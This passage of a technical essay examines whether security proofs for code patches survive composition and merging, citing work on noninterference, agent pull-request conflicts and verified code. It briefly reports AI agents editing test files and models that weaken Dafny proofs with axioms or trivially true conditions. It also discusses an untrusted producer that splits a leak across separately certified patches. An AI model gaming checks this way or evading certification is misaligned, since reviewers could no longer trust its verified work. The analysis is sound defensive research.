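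Separability survives every connection in the table, but few useful systems satisfy it. For example, a system that keeps a confidential journal of public activity fails because its secret outputs depend on public events, even though it leaks no secrets. In their 1997 paper, Zakinthinos and Lee define a weaker requirement, the perfect security property, which allows such a journal. They prove that it survives composition and that it is the weakest requirement, in the possibilistic sense, that stops all flow from secret to public. A consumer can therefore have both a useful system and a requirement that composes, but the components have to satisfy the perfect security property from the start. A certificate for generalised noninterference does not establish this, because generalised noninterference is a weaker requirement.

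McLean's framework is also less general than it first appeared. With one secret and one public user, it has only 81 basic recipes for assembling the third trace. Halpern and Petride prove in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* that none of these captures nondeducibility on strategies, which requires that the public user learn nothing about the rule the secret user follows to choose inputs. They also show that two requirements can each have a recipe while their conjunction has none. An example is generalised noninterference in both directions, where neither side's inputs may affect what the other side sees.

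More general functions fix this, and under mild conditions they can express every security property. Halpern and Petride acknowledge that the general construction is of little use, because building the function requires already knowing which systems satisfy the property. Their results limit which properties the framework can express but don't affect its theorems about composition. If two requirements each survive a connection, they also survive it together, whether or not a single function describes them both.

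### A proof of the whole may need more than the parts' certificates

Later work approaches the problem through proofs about program text. In ordinary Hoare logic, a statement {P} C {Q} means that if program C starts in a state satisfying P and finishes, its final state satisfies Q. Dardinier and Müller let P and Q describe *sets* of states, so that one statement can compare many runs. If l is the only public variable, noninterference becomes

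{all states agree on l} C {all states agree on l}

They prove in Isabelle that their logic is sound and complete for runs that finish. Completeness means that every true statement of this form has a proof. Two programs run one after the other form a longer program, so a proof exists whenever the combination satisfies the policy, even if the policy does not survive composition in general. If the combination breaks the policy, that can be proved in the logic too. In the XOR example, a run with s = 1 can publish the pair (0, 1), but no run with s = 0 can, which refutes generalised noninterference.

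There may be no proof that uses only the existing certificates. Suppose program C₁ satisfies generalised noninterference and C₂, which runs after it, satisfies strict noninterference. The core rules of the logic cannot combine these certificates to show that the sequence satisfies generalised noninterference, the weaker policy. The certificate for C₂ applies only when all states agree on the public value, and C₁ may leave different public values in different runs. Because the logic is complete, more precise statements about C₁ and C₂ could be combined, but somebody has to find and prove them.

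Dardinier and Müller add a rule that handles this case. It splits the states that C₁ leaves behind into groups whose states share the same public value, applies the certificate for C₂ to each group separately, and then combines the results. The proof still needs a guarantee, which neither certificate contains, that the secret does not affect whether C₂ finishes. Otherwise, an observer who saw a result could rule out the secrets for which C₂ never finishes.

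For the XOR pair, the more precise statements are "A publishes s ⊕ k" and "B publishes k". Anyone who has both statements can work out the leak. The statement "A's output is independent of s" is true but omits the detail needed to do so. A consumer could therefore require certificates to describe what each component computes, not just that it complies. At the extreme, such a description is as detailed as the code, and almost any edit makes it obsolete. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that the proof is short or easy to find. It assumes that P and Q can be arbitrary mathematical conditions, some of which a practical certificate format may be unable to express.

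Composition can also help the consumer. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, points out that if nothing connects the components that handle secrets to those that handle public data, the whole satisfies most of these requirements without separate proofs for each component. Incer and colleagues give a less obvious example. Let f be a function of public data p. One component outputs f(p) internally whenever a secret S is zero, and may do anything otherwise. Another does the same whenever S is not zero. Either might leak S by itself. A third component reads S and passes on the first component's result if S is zero and the second's otherwise. The final output is then always f(p), which reveals nothing about S. A rule that banned code from reading S near an output would reject the third component, even though it makes the system secure.

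Incer and colleagues calculate the specification of that third component. Their *quotient* takes the policy for the whole system and the contracts of the existing parts, and gives the weakest requirement on a new part that makes the completed system comply. A consumer of patches would like to publish something close to this, stating what the next patch must satisfy given everything already merged.

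### From connected components to patches

These theorems cover systems built by connecting components with fixed boundaries. A patch fits this description if it adds a component and leaves the existing code unchanged. The consumer can then keep the old certificates, require one for the new component and examine the connections. A new connection can stop a theorem from applying even if every component's certificate is still valid. Suppose data flows one way, from the company's logger to its uploader, and a patch adds a component that feeds the vendor's replies back into the logger. The patch closes a loop, so if the certificates are for generalised noninterference, the theorem for one-way connections no longer applies.

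Most patches edit existing code, and a certificate for the old version of a component is not generally evidence about the new one. Patches that only remove behaviour are an exception. If every run of the new version was already a possible run of the old one, all properties of traces carry over. So does strict noninterference, because the new version has fewer pairs of runs to compare.

Generalised noninterference requires certain runs to exist, so a patch can break it just by making a program more predictable. Dardinier and Müller give a program that publishes the secret h plus an arbitrary integer y. Suppose a patch limits y to at most 9, perhaps to keep the published numbers small. Every run of the patched program was already possible before, so the patch preserves safety properties and any other property that can be checked one run at a time. But an observer who sees 20 now knows that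 h is at least 11. McLean gives conditions under which removing behaviour is harmless, but describes such conditions as very restrictive in general.

The log-and-upload example departs further from the theory. Its two certificates cover alternative versions of the complete system, and merging both patches produces a third version rather than connecting the first two. This third version can have traces that neither of the others had. The proof for trace properties relied on each component keeping to its own traces, which nothing guarantees when two patches edit the same program. Even a safety property, which survives connection, can therefore fail in a merge. To use the theorems, the consumer has to divide the merged state into components and obtain certificates for their current versions.

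The division between components has to be real. McLean proves that two systems running side by side with no connection satisfy a requirement of this kind exactly when each of them does. The XOR pair is consistent with this result because A and B share k, so they are not separate systems in McLean's sense even though they send each other nothing. Components of an ordinary codebase may share memory, files, a clock and a source of random numbers, and a certificate that covers only the messages between them does not account for any of these.

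The quotient has a similar problem because it depends on the base. Suppose the base generates a secret k and publishes nothing, one patch adds component A, and another adds component B. The consumer calculates the quotient, which is the requirement a new part must satisfy, and each patch meets it. Merging A changes the requirement so that B no longer meets it. A consumer who checks both patches against the original requirement will accept both and publish the secret.

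## Patches that work alone and fail together

*Interference* is a failure that appears when two or more patches are combined but not when any of them is applied alone. Honest producers can cause it by working in parallel from the same base, as AI coding agents often do. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened, in data from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request to the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, most often OpenAI's Codex.

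### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

Xu and colleagues distinguish three layers of conflict. In a *textual conflict*, both patches change the same lines, or one edits a file that the other deletes, and the version-control program git cannot combine them. In a *build conflict*, git merges the text but the result does not compile or fails static analysis. For example, one patch may add a required argument to a function while the other adds a call without that argument. In a *semantic conflict*, the merged code builds but behaves wrongly because one patch breaks an assumption that the other relies on. The log-and-upload patches conflict semantically. Git can merge them, the result builds, and the logging and the upload both work as intended.

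Most measurements concern textual conflicts, which are the easiest to count. Xu and colleagues replayed the merge of one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and got a result for 716. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. The same three researchers were more cautious about this gap in a later paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), which compared only the 60 repositories that had pairs of both kinds. The rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset by Ogenrwot and Businge, covers a related problem, conflicts between an agent's pull request and its target branch. According to Xu and colleagues, 27.67% of the pull requests in the dataset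 had such a conflict.

Merge conflicts are common but not especially dangerous, because git stops the merge until someone resolves them. The resolution still needs checking, since it is new code that neither patch's certificate covers.

Examining only pairs of patches that edit the same file would save effort, but Subramanian and colleagues found that it would miss many conflicts. Of 167 pairs with a textual conflict, 79 had no edited file in common. A pull request lists the files that differ from its own base, while git compares both branches with their latest common ancestor. A branch can therefore bring older changes into the merge that its pull request does not list. The researchers were able to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs on a common base, and all 48 then merged cleanly.

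Replaying a merge locally took a median of 0.02 seconds, so there is little reason to guess whether patches will conflict textually. But Subramanian and colleagues stress that a clean merge does not show whether the code compiles or what it does. They suggest treating text, build, tests and specification as separate claims, each with its own checker.

### The stale price

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example of a semantic conflict. A service reads and writes prices directly in a database. Patch A adds an in-memory cache to speed up repeated queries, and changes the existing update function so that updating a price removes the old copy from the cache. Patch B, written from the same base, adds a bulk update that writes many prices straight to the database.

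Each patch is correct alone. With only patch A, every price change goes through the function that clears the cache. With only patch B, there is no cache to clear. Git merges them without complaint, and then this can happen:

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Query returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | None | |
| First query | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bulk update to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| Second query | 80 | 100 | 100 |

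The second query should return 80. Patch A introduced a rule that every price change must clear the cached copy, and patch B's author had no way of knowing this. In contract terms, the cache guarantees current prices on the assumption that all writes follow the rule, and patch B makes that assumption false without touching the cache.

A test detects the fault only if it reads a price, changes it in bulk and reads it again. A test that does the bulk update before its first query will pass, because the cache is still empty and the query goes to the database. Whoever wrote patch B would have no particular reason to write a test that reads the price first, since the base has no cache.

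### Counting interference

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure such failures. Let F₁ be the set of tests that fail with patch 1 alone, F₂ the set that fail with patch 2 alone, and F the set that fail after merging both. The measure is

Δ = the number of tests in F that are in neither F₁ nor F₂

If one test already fails with patch 1 alone, and that test and two others fail after the merge, Δ is 2. One defect can make several tests fail, so a Δ of 2 doesn't necessarily mean there are two defects. The researchers therefore also report whether Δ is greater than zero, and they compare counts only for the same set of tests.

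The merge uses exactly the patches that the agents wrote when working alone, so a difference between two attempts at the same task cannot be mistaken for interference. As a further precaution, every condition uses the same combined set of tests from both tasks.

The researchers adopted the second precaution after making a mistake. At first they ran only task 1's tests on patch 1 and only task 2's tests on patch 2, but ran both sets on the merged code. If patch 2 broke one of task 1's tests on its own, the failure showed up only after the merge and was counted as interference. Agents had also edited test files, which sometimes prevented the proper tests from being applied consistently. After the researchers discarded those edits and ran both sets of tests on each patch and on the merged code, almost all the apparent interference disappeared.

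A consumer can make the same mistake if each producer certifies only the requirements relevant to its own patch. The consumer may then blame a violation found after the merge on the combination of patches, when one patch caused it alone. Checking each patch against the complete policy would have caught the violation earlier.

### One failure in 834 runs, and 105 in 108

STALE's first set of real tasks comes from the history of Django, a Python web framework. Xia and colleagues took 685 merged pull requests and formed 4,262 pairs that edited at least one common file. They kept the 417 pairs in which the two human patches merged cleanly on a shared base and each patch's tests failed on that base but passed once the patch was added. Agents running a GPT-5-class model then wrote their own patches for both tasks in each pair, without seeing each other's changes.

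Only one of 834 runs showed interference, and in that run a single test failed. According to the researchers, this is because development and review had already made the original changes compatible. The tasks given to the agents were therefore compatible too, even though the agents wrote new code. The tests may also have missed some failures, because they came from the individual pull requests and covered joint behaviour only if somebody had thought to test it. The selection process also removed all pairs whose human patches conflicted textually, about 36% of candidates in a representative batch. The result is good evidence that reviewed history contains few visible failures of this kind, but weaker evidence about code that agents submit before anyone has reviewed it.

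For the other Django experiment, the researchers created the conflict themselves. For each of 12 real helper functions, they wrote a patch that renamed it, added a required argument, or wrapped its result in a new type of object. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, wrote the other patch, which had to use the helper. One helper, phone2numeric, turns the letters in a telephone number into digits. GPT-5.5 had to write a function that removes spaces and hyphens and then calls phone2numeric. Its code worked on the base. After the merge, the code still used the helper's old name, which no longer existed, and the program stopped with an error.

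With three attempts at each of the 36 combinations, interference appeared in 105 of 108 runs (97%). A more capable model would probably do no better under these conditions, because it could not learn the helper's new name from the base.

In a further 108 runs, the agent received a short message describing the completed change to the helper, and 89 runs (82%) succeeded. Some of the others failed because the agent edited the helper, which caused a textual conflict. The result was clearer in a version with artificial helpers, where the average number of interfering test failures fell from 2.50 to 0.04 when the agent received such a message.

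Xia and colleagues warn that the constructed rates do not estimate how often interference occurs in practice. They scripted a breaking change and required the agent to use the function that the change broke, which guarantees a dependency that most pairs of patches lack. They say that measuring the real rate would require records of agents working in parallel before review or repair, including their starting commits and intermediate versions.

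The constructed failures are also unusually easy to detect. A compiler for a strictly typed language would reject most of them, so they would count as build conflicts there, and in Python the first test that runs the affected line will usually expose them. The stale price is harder to catch because the program keeps running and returns a plausible number. The log-and-upload leak is harder still, since separate tests of the logger and the uploader should both pass. STALE would record it as interference only if its tests included the confidentiality policy.

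### Proving that a merge keeps both changes

Tests cover only the cases that somebody chose to run. In *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges*, Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri define a condition that covers every input. Let O be the base, A and B the two patched versions, and M the proposed merge. Start all four in the same state and compare one output at a time, writing O, A, B and M for its value in each version. M is *semantically conflict-free* if, for every starting state from which all four finish and for every output:

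A ≠ O ⇒ M = A

B ≠ O ⇒ M = B

A = O and B = O ⇒ M = O

The definition requires the merge to keep every change that either patch makes to an output and to introduce no others. For example, suppose the base outputs x, and two developers fix the same bug by adding the line x := x + 1 in different places. A textual merge keeps both lines. Starting from x = 0, the base outputs 0, each patched version outputs 1, and the merge outputs 2. Git reports no conflict, but the merge violates the definition because neither patch changes the output to 2.

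The definition implies that every output of a conflict-free merge equals the corresponding output of A or of B for the same input. So if the policy judges each output separately, and A and B both satisfy it, the merge does too. In the log-and-upload example, the output is the content of the nightly upload. Patch 1 alone does not change it, so a conflict-free merge would have to upload what the service uploads with patch 2 alone. The actual merge adds customer records to the upload, so it is not conflict-free.

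The result does not extend to policies about combinations of outputs. If two patches each add one component of the XOR example, the merged program publishes each value exactly as its patch would alone, so the merge is conflict-free but still reveals the secret. Similarly, if a spending limit is 100 euros and each of two patches adds a separate payment of 60 euros, the merged program makes both payments and exceeds the limit.

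The definition can also be too strict. Suppose a price is 100, one patch adds 20% tax, and another gives a 10% discount. The patched versions return 120 and 90, and the company presumably wants 108. The definition requires the merge to return both 120 and 90, so no merge can satisfy it. In this case, a warning means only that someone has to decide how to combine the changes.

#### How SafeMerge checks it

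The paper's tool, SafeMerge, checks the condition for Java methods. It first finds the code that all four versions share, leaves a hole wherever they differ, and records what fills the holes in each version. It then assumes that the four versions start in identical states and works out how their variables can differ at the end.

SafeMerge treats unchanged code as an unknown function of the variables it depends on. If those variables are equal in two versions, the results are equal too, so the tool doesn't have to analyze what the code computes. It analyzes the contents of the holes precisely, by constructing a program that runs the four alternatives together. In loops, it looks for equalities between versions that hold after every pass. Finally, it uses a solver to check whether the facts it has established imply the three conditions.

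One of the paper's examples comes from RxJava, a Java library. The base sets a variable called time inside a loop. One version moves one such assignment to just after the loop, and another adds a condition to a call inside the loop. SafeMerge establishes that the first edit affects only time, the second affects only a variable called value, and the merge preserves both effects. It can do this without knowing how many items the loop will process.

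The researchers looked for merges in nine Java projects where both sides had modified the same method. After they removed methods without side effects and those with features that SafeMerge can't handle, 52 remained. SafeMerge verified 39 of them, taking half a second on average, and warned about 13. Manual inspection showed that 11 of the warnings identified real violations of the definition and two were false alarms.

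Of the 52 merges, 38 had no textual conflict according to kdiff3, a common merge tool, yet three of those 38 were real violations. The other eight violations were in merges with textual conflicts, which developers had probably resolved by hand. Some of these violations may have been deliberate. In one, for example, the merge kept one side's change to a condition and dropped part of the other's. These figures are a poor guide to how often merges fail in general, because the researchers selected cases where both sides had changed the same method.

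SafeMerge's main limit is that it reads only the class file containing the modified method and assumes that methods called from other classes haven't changed. Parallel patches often break this assumption. The logger and the uploader would probably be in separate files, so the tool would not detect the leak, even though the definition excludes it. SafeMerge's analysis is also unsound for concurrent code and does not handle exceptions.

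### Giving producers shared information

Honest producers can avoid much interference if they know what the others are doing. The messages in STALE were ideal for this because the researchers generated them from a completed change and made them accurate. Agents still at work could describe only their plans or an unfinished patch, and Xia and colleagues did not test how well such messages would work.

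Knowing that two patches disagree may also be less useful than knowing what the code is supposed to do. Suppose two agents write different methods of one class. One stores student records in a list, and the other expects a dictionary indexed by name. A third agent can learn from a report of the mismatch where the problem is, but not which structure the rest of the program needs. A shared specification could provide that with the line "records are in a dictionary indexed by student name", ideally before anyone writes code. For the stale price, the corresponding line would be "every price change clears the cache". Patch B's author would have to see it while both patches were still in progress, because the base contains no such rule.

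Doing less work in parallel is another way to avoid these accidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a study, CooperBench, in which two models working together performed worse than one alone. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports a modest benefit from letting a main agent delegate parts of a whole program to subagents. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well. The subagents also wrote more modular code, which helped on some hard tasks but could break the program where modules depended on each other.

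So a consumer might give closely connected changes to one agent, in sequence, without losing much. Lyu and colleagues studied programs built from scratch, and the tradeoff may be different for a large existing codebase with many independent repairs. Working in sequence also helps only when the problem is that a producer doesn't know about another patch. It doesn't stop a single producer that plans to combine two patches, since that producer already knows about both.

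### Accidental rates and a producer that chooses its patches

The two Django experiments support the view that a low rate of accidental interference is poor evidence about a producer that plans its patches. Interference was very rare between pairs of patches from ordinary project history, but it appeared in almost every run when researchers who understood the dependency wrote one of the patches.

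The 97% figure does not estimate a hostile producer's success rate either, because those failures stop the program, and a consumer who runs the tests on the merged code would reject it. STALE does not measure how many combinations would break the policy and still pass the consumer's checks, which depends largely on how well the checks cover the policy.

The rate of accidental interference is more useful for planning the consumer's own work. If honest patches rarely interfere, a check of the merged state will raise few alarms, and engineers will have time to investigate each one properly. Frequent accidents would make a deliberate violation easier to dismiss as another accident. Nobody yet knows which situation a team of parallel agents is in, because the low rate comes from tasks that had already been through review.

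Messages between producers reduce accidents only if the messages are true and complete, and an untrusted producer has no obligation to make them so. A whole-state certificate for the exact version the consumer will run does not depend on what the producers told each other.

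## Certificates that rest on unproved assumptions

The usual way to avoid re-proving the whole codebase for every patch is to prove each module separately and combine the results. Most of the old proofs then remain usable when one module changes. But each proof assumes something about the rest of the code, and the combined result holds only if somebody has proved those assumptions and they are still true.

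### How local proofs add up

Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "module M guarantees G in any surroundings that meet assumption A". The *assume-guarantee rule* combines two such contracts:

if ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩

Here ∥ means that the modules run together, and "true" is an assumption that always holds. M₁ guarantees A without assuming anything, and M₂ assumes only A. The rule works for policies about single runs, but not always for hyperproperties.

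Suppose a service sends messages in batches. A settings module reads the batch size b from a file and replaces any value below 1 with 1, so it guarantees b ≥ 1 whatever the file contains. A scheduler divides the number of waiting messages by b, and guarantees that it never divides by zero as long as b ≥ 1. By the rule, the two together never divide by zero. The scheduler's author doesn't have to read the settings module, and anyone can rewrite that module if the new version still guarantees b ≥ 1. Guaranteeing only b ≥ 0 would not be enough, because b could then be 0.

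For code that shares memory, *separation logic* provides another way to reuse a proof. It uses the {P} C {Q} statements of Hoare logic, which here also mean that C touches only the memory that P describes, apart from any new memory it requests. The *frame rule* is then:

if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

P ∗ R means that memory divides into two non-overlapping parts, one satisfying P and the other satisfying R. (C must also not assign to any variable that R mentions.) A proof about the memory that C touches therefore stays valid whatever the rest of memory contains.

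Suppose locations x and y both hold 3, and C writes 4 to x. If ∗ were an ordinary "and", we couldn't conclude that y still holds 3, because x and y might name the same location. The ∗ rules this out. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds an item to the end of a list. Its contract requires a list without cycles and guarantees that the function returns one. The proof covers every program that calls the function, however many other lists the program keeps.

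Under the frame rule, a patch that adds code with its own memory leaves the existing proofs intact, provided the new code stays within that memory. One unverified C routine that writes to a wrong address can change data on which a proof elsewhere depends. The rule also covers only what the proof describes. If a proof doesn't describe file contents, the rule provides no protection when two modules communicate through a log.

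### An assumption that nobody proves

If the settings module comes from an outside library without a certificate, the scheduler's certificate is still valid. But its assumption that b ≥ 1 is unproved, so the program may divide by zero.

Verification tools allow such gaps deliberately. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets programmers assume a fact without proof, declare a statement an axiom, or state that a routine's code is elsewhere. These features have legitimate uses, since no project can verify the operating system and every library it depends on. But Dafny can accept a file that uses them just as it accepts one with complete proofs.

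*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Dafny code and repairs it in response to the verifier's errors. Before running the verifier, the system rejects any file that contains one of these constructs or lacks one of the original preconditions or postconditions. A second model then looks for subtler changes, such as a condition rewritten so that it is always true. Anyone who accepts patches should also check for added preconditions, because each one weakens the contract even if all the original clauses remain.

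Banning unproved assumptions is practical for self-contained exercises like those in *AxDafny*. In an ordinary codebase, the consumer will have to accept some, but can at least list each one with the name of someone responsible for it.

### Two modules that rely on each other

Suppose the company keeps a list of approved upload addresses. After each restart, the service loads the list from a backup, and every night the backup module copies the service's list. The service guarantees that its list contains only approved addresses if the backup's list does, and the backup module guarantees that its list contains only approved addresses if the service's list does. Both contracts are true. A consumer who only matches assumptions with guarantees will find a match for every assumption. But if an unapproved address is already in both lists, it stays there indefinitely without violating either contract.

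The certificates establish G₂ ⇒ G₁ and G₁ ⇒ G₂, where G₁ and G₂ are the two guarantees. Both implications are true when both guarantees are false, so together they prove neither guarantee.

For safety properties, induction over time can justify circular assumptions. If G₁ and G₂ hold at the start, and each holds at step t + 1 whenever the other has held up to step t, then both always hold. The argument about malformed messages in the section on composition had this form. The address lists lack a proof that both are clean at the start. The induction also fails if two modules each compute a value from the other's value at the same moment, because neither has an earlier step to rely on. A consumer that records which certificate supports which can find circles automatically and require an induction proof for each.

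### A patch that removes an old certificate's support

Let N be the claim that the diagnostic log contains no customer records, and P the policy that such records never leave the service. Suppose patch 2, the nightly upload, arrives first and is the only way for data to leave. The consumer then holds two certificates:

⟨true⟩ logger ⟨N⟩ and ⟨N⟩ uploader ⟨P⟩

P follows from the assume-guarantee rule, so the consumer is right to merge patch 2. Patch 1 then makes the logger write customer records, and comes with a valid certificate that the new logger writes only to the service's own disk. The uploader's certificate is still valid, because the uploader's code is unchanged and the certificate guarantees P only if N holds. But the certificate for N covers only the old logger. A consumer who checks only that each module has a valid certificate will merge patch 1 and leak the records.

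If patch 1 arrives first, nobody ever proves N for the logger that the uploader reads from. The leak is then an ordinary case of an unproved assumption, and the consumer can catch it when the uploader arrives. If patch 2 arrives first, the consumer has to recheck a conclusion that was correct when it was reached.

### Recording what each certificate relies on

To do that, the consumer needs to keep the links between certificates as well as the certificates themselves.

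| Record | Claim | Relies on | After patch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The log contains no customer records | Logger's code | Withdrawn, since the logger changed |
| 2 | Uploads contain no customer records if the log contains none | Uploader's code | Valid |
| 3 | Customer records never leave the service | Records 1 and 2 | Withdrawn, since record 1 is |

When a patch arrives, the consumer withdraws every record about code that the patch changes and every record that relies on those, directly or indirectly. The patch can merge only when new certificates show that the policy holds again. The producer of patch 1 could change it to write customer records to a separate file, then prove N for the diagnostic log again. Or someone could change the uploader to remove customer records, then prove P without assuming N.

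Following the links is quick because the consumer has to visit each one at most once. Redoing proofs takes more work, but often only some of the affected proofs need to be redone. If a patch only corrects the spelling of an error message in the logger, a new proof of N for the changed code also restores record 3, because the uploader depends on N and not on how the logger achieves it.

If the current code supports every assumption, and every circular set of assumptions has an induction proof, the records together form a whole-state certificate, and the earlier guarantee for sequences of patches applies. The guarantee no longer applies once the consumer accepts even one unsupported assumption or one circular set without an induction proof.

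The checker should work out the dependencies from the proofs, since an untrusted producer's own list might be incomplete. ProofPatch already does something similar for the definitions behind a reviewed theorem. A sound proof of P can't omit N, because P doesn't follow without it. But if the formal description of the system leaves out what files contain, the policy can't express the leak and no proof will include N.

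### How proof-carrying contracts combine commitments

Ciliberto and colleagues face a similar problem when one agent uses several services. They package each service as a *capability module* containing tools, models of what the tools can do, and proofs. The proofs establish that each model covers everything its tool can do, and that the module's records continue to match the outside world. A module also describes what may change while none of its tools is running. A payment module, for instance, has to allow for late charges from earlier instructions.

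Suppose a contract combines a payment module with a booking module. The local proofs still hold if the booking module's proofs allow every change to bookings that can happen during a payment, and the payment module's proofs allow every change to payments that can happen during a booking. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that giving the modules separate records does not ensure this. Each combination requires a check of this condition, but the proofs inside the modules do not have to be redone.

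Proofs about individual modules are not enough to enforce a shared spending limit. Suppose two payment modules share a budget of 2,000 euros, and each has a proof that its charges stay within the amount it has reserved. If each reserves 1,500 euros, both proofs are valid but the agent can spend 3,000. The budget is guaranteed only if the two reservations total at most 2,000 euros, and neither module's proof covers that condition. The scheme handles this correctly because it applies the policy's constraints to the combined state and requires a proof that each tool call preserves them.

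Existing code can also break a claim that new code introduces. Suppose a travel application adds a register of completed purchases. If an entry means that the hotel issued a confirmation, it stays true after a cancellation. If it means that the hotel is still holding the room, the existing cancellation tool can make it false without changing the register. Patch 1 broke an existing claim, so the consumer has to check new code against existing claims as well as existing code against new claims.

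Ciliberto and colleagues arrange the supporting conditions in a tree. If a payment provider changes its access policy, the tree shows which contracts need review. Some branches end in a promise by a named party or a risk that everyone has agreed to accept, rather than a proof. That seems reasonable for a travel contract, but a consumer of untrusted code should make sure the producer is not one of the parties making promises. The construction also requires modules that don't share state. Most codebases would need an extension to handle shared resources, and Ciliberto and colleagues suggest separation logic as a possible one.

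### Proofs that establish very little

A proof is *vacuous* if its claim rules out almost nothing. For example, a module that has both b ≥ 1 and b = 0 as preconditions can "guarantee" anything, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A proof is also vacuous if its postcondition is true of every program, or if it concerns only code that cannot run in the checked configuration.

Following the links from the policy down to the code gives some protection, because nobody can prove an impossible assumption and an empty guarantee can't support another module. The danger is greater for a consumer who counts accepted certificates without checking what follows from them.

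Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how misleading such a count can be. They rebuilt an existing pipeline in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a tool then translates it into Python, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. For each accepted program, they checked whether it had a postcondition and whether any postcondition referred to a predicate or function from the separate specification file. The table gives results for three sets of programming problems.

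| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts (share of all samples) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Has a postcondition (share of accepted) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Postcondition refers to the specification (share of accepted) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Much of this is due to the prompt, whose example contains a method with no postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny's acceptance therefore established that the code was well formed and would terminate, but not that it gave correct answers. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting only the acceptance rate and do not fault the pipeline itself.

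Since 92.6% of the HumanEval samples passed the standard tests, the 1.9% doesn't mean that the programs were wrong. It also doesn't mean that the other certificates were worthless, because the structural test rejects some meaningful postconditions. For example, "the result is twice x" fails because it names nothing from the specification file. The test also accepts meaningless postconditions, such as one that names a predicate defined as "true".

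Passing the test also doesn't prove that the specification is right. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a predicate called MaxCorrect, which is supposed to describe the largest number in a list but accepts any non-negative number. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program can return 0 and still have a valid certificate that refers to the specification.

Their own pipeline rejects every component that fails the structural test. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain some of these failures, but so could faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests. Of the 1,316 verified samples in the second set that passed the tests, only 535 passed four stricter checks, one of which runs the postcondition on right and wrong answers.

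Specifications also omit requirements nobody thought to include. Breen and colleagues compiled 75 verified solutions to easy competition problems into Python, and only 32 passed the original tests. The other 43 all ran out of time or memory, which their specifications didn't limit.

### Whether AI can write proofs that span modules

Everything so far assumes that the producer can supply the proofs. AI models have become good at this for single programs. On DafnyBench, where a model must restore hints removed from verified programs, the best single-model score rose from about 68% to about 89%, according to the May 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. *AxDafny* reached 92.7% in June.

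Separation logic appears to be harder. Fan and colleagues asked models to annotate 303 C functions for VeriFast, a verifier based on this logic, and 31.4% of the results passed. Most errors came from poor knowledge of the verifier, including its treatment of memory, rather than from weak logical reasoning in general. Better training or feedback might therefore help considerably.

Proofs that cross function boundaries were much harder still for models in 2025. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DafnyComp, a set of 300 programs that each pass data through a chain of two to five functions. The functions' contracts were removed, and models had to write new ones that Dafny would accept. In the September 2025 version, the best model succeeded on 7% of programs within eight attempts. The version presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Xu, Li and colleagues,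 2026), gives 2% for the chains and adds 100 programs with branching calls, which models also found difficult.

The most common fault in the 2025 version was a fragile specification, which occurred in 39.2% of cases. If a function's postcondition is slightly too weak, it doesn't guarantee the next function's precondition, so the proof fails later in the chain even though each function looks reasonable. In the batch example, this would happen if one function guaranteed only b ≥ 0 and the next required b ≥ 1.

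These figures shouldn't count as a limit on AI in general, because the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long superseded. Specialised training helped even then. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DafnyComp, reports that models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, trained on the verifier's feedback, outperformed all the strong models used for comparison.

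*Vero* (August 2026) tests agents on 43 complete Lean repositories, each with several modules, for which they must write both the code and the proofs. The strongest agents passed more than 80% of individual specifications, but failed to find invariants that the modules share or to keep the whole repository consistent. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (October 2026) reported that CoCo-Prover, a system that keeps a lasting record of the proof's structure, solved up to 26 of the 43 tasks (60.5%), while ordinary coding agents solved at most three (7.0%).

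That is rapid progress, and Philipp's verification farm suggests agents can do more on a project designed for proof from the start. But writing a verified repository is a different task from patching one that already has proofs. *Vero* leaves tests of incremental maintenance to future work. *SWE-Proof* (September 2026) comes closer, with specifications, code and proofs for 500 tasks based on real software issues. The most useful measurement for a consumer would be how often an agent can restore all the certificates its own patch invalidates.

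### Error bounds that add up along a pipeline

*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) proposes a different kind of compositional certificate, for the process that writes the code. An AI system might turn a prompt into a contract, generate code from the contract, and check the code before committing it. Each stage is partly random. Priami asks how much the results can change when one part is replaced, for example by rewording the prompt or using another model.

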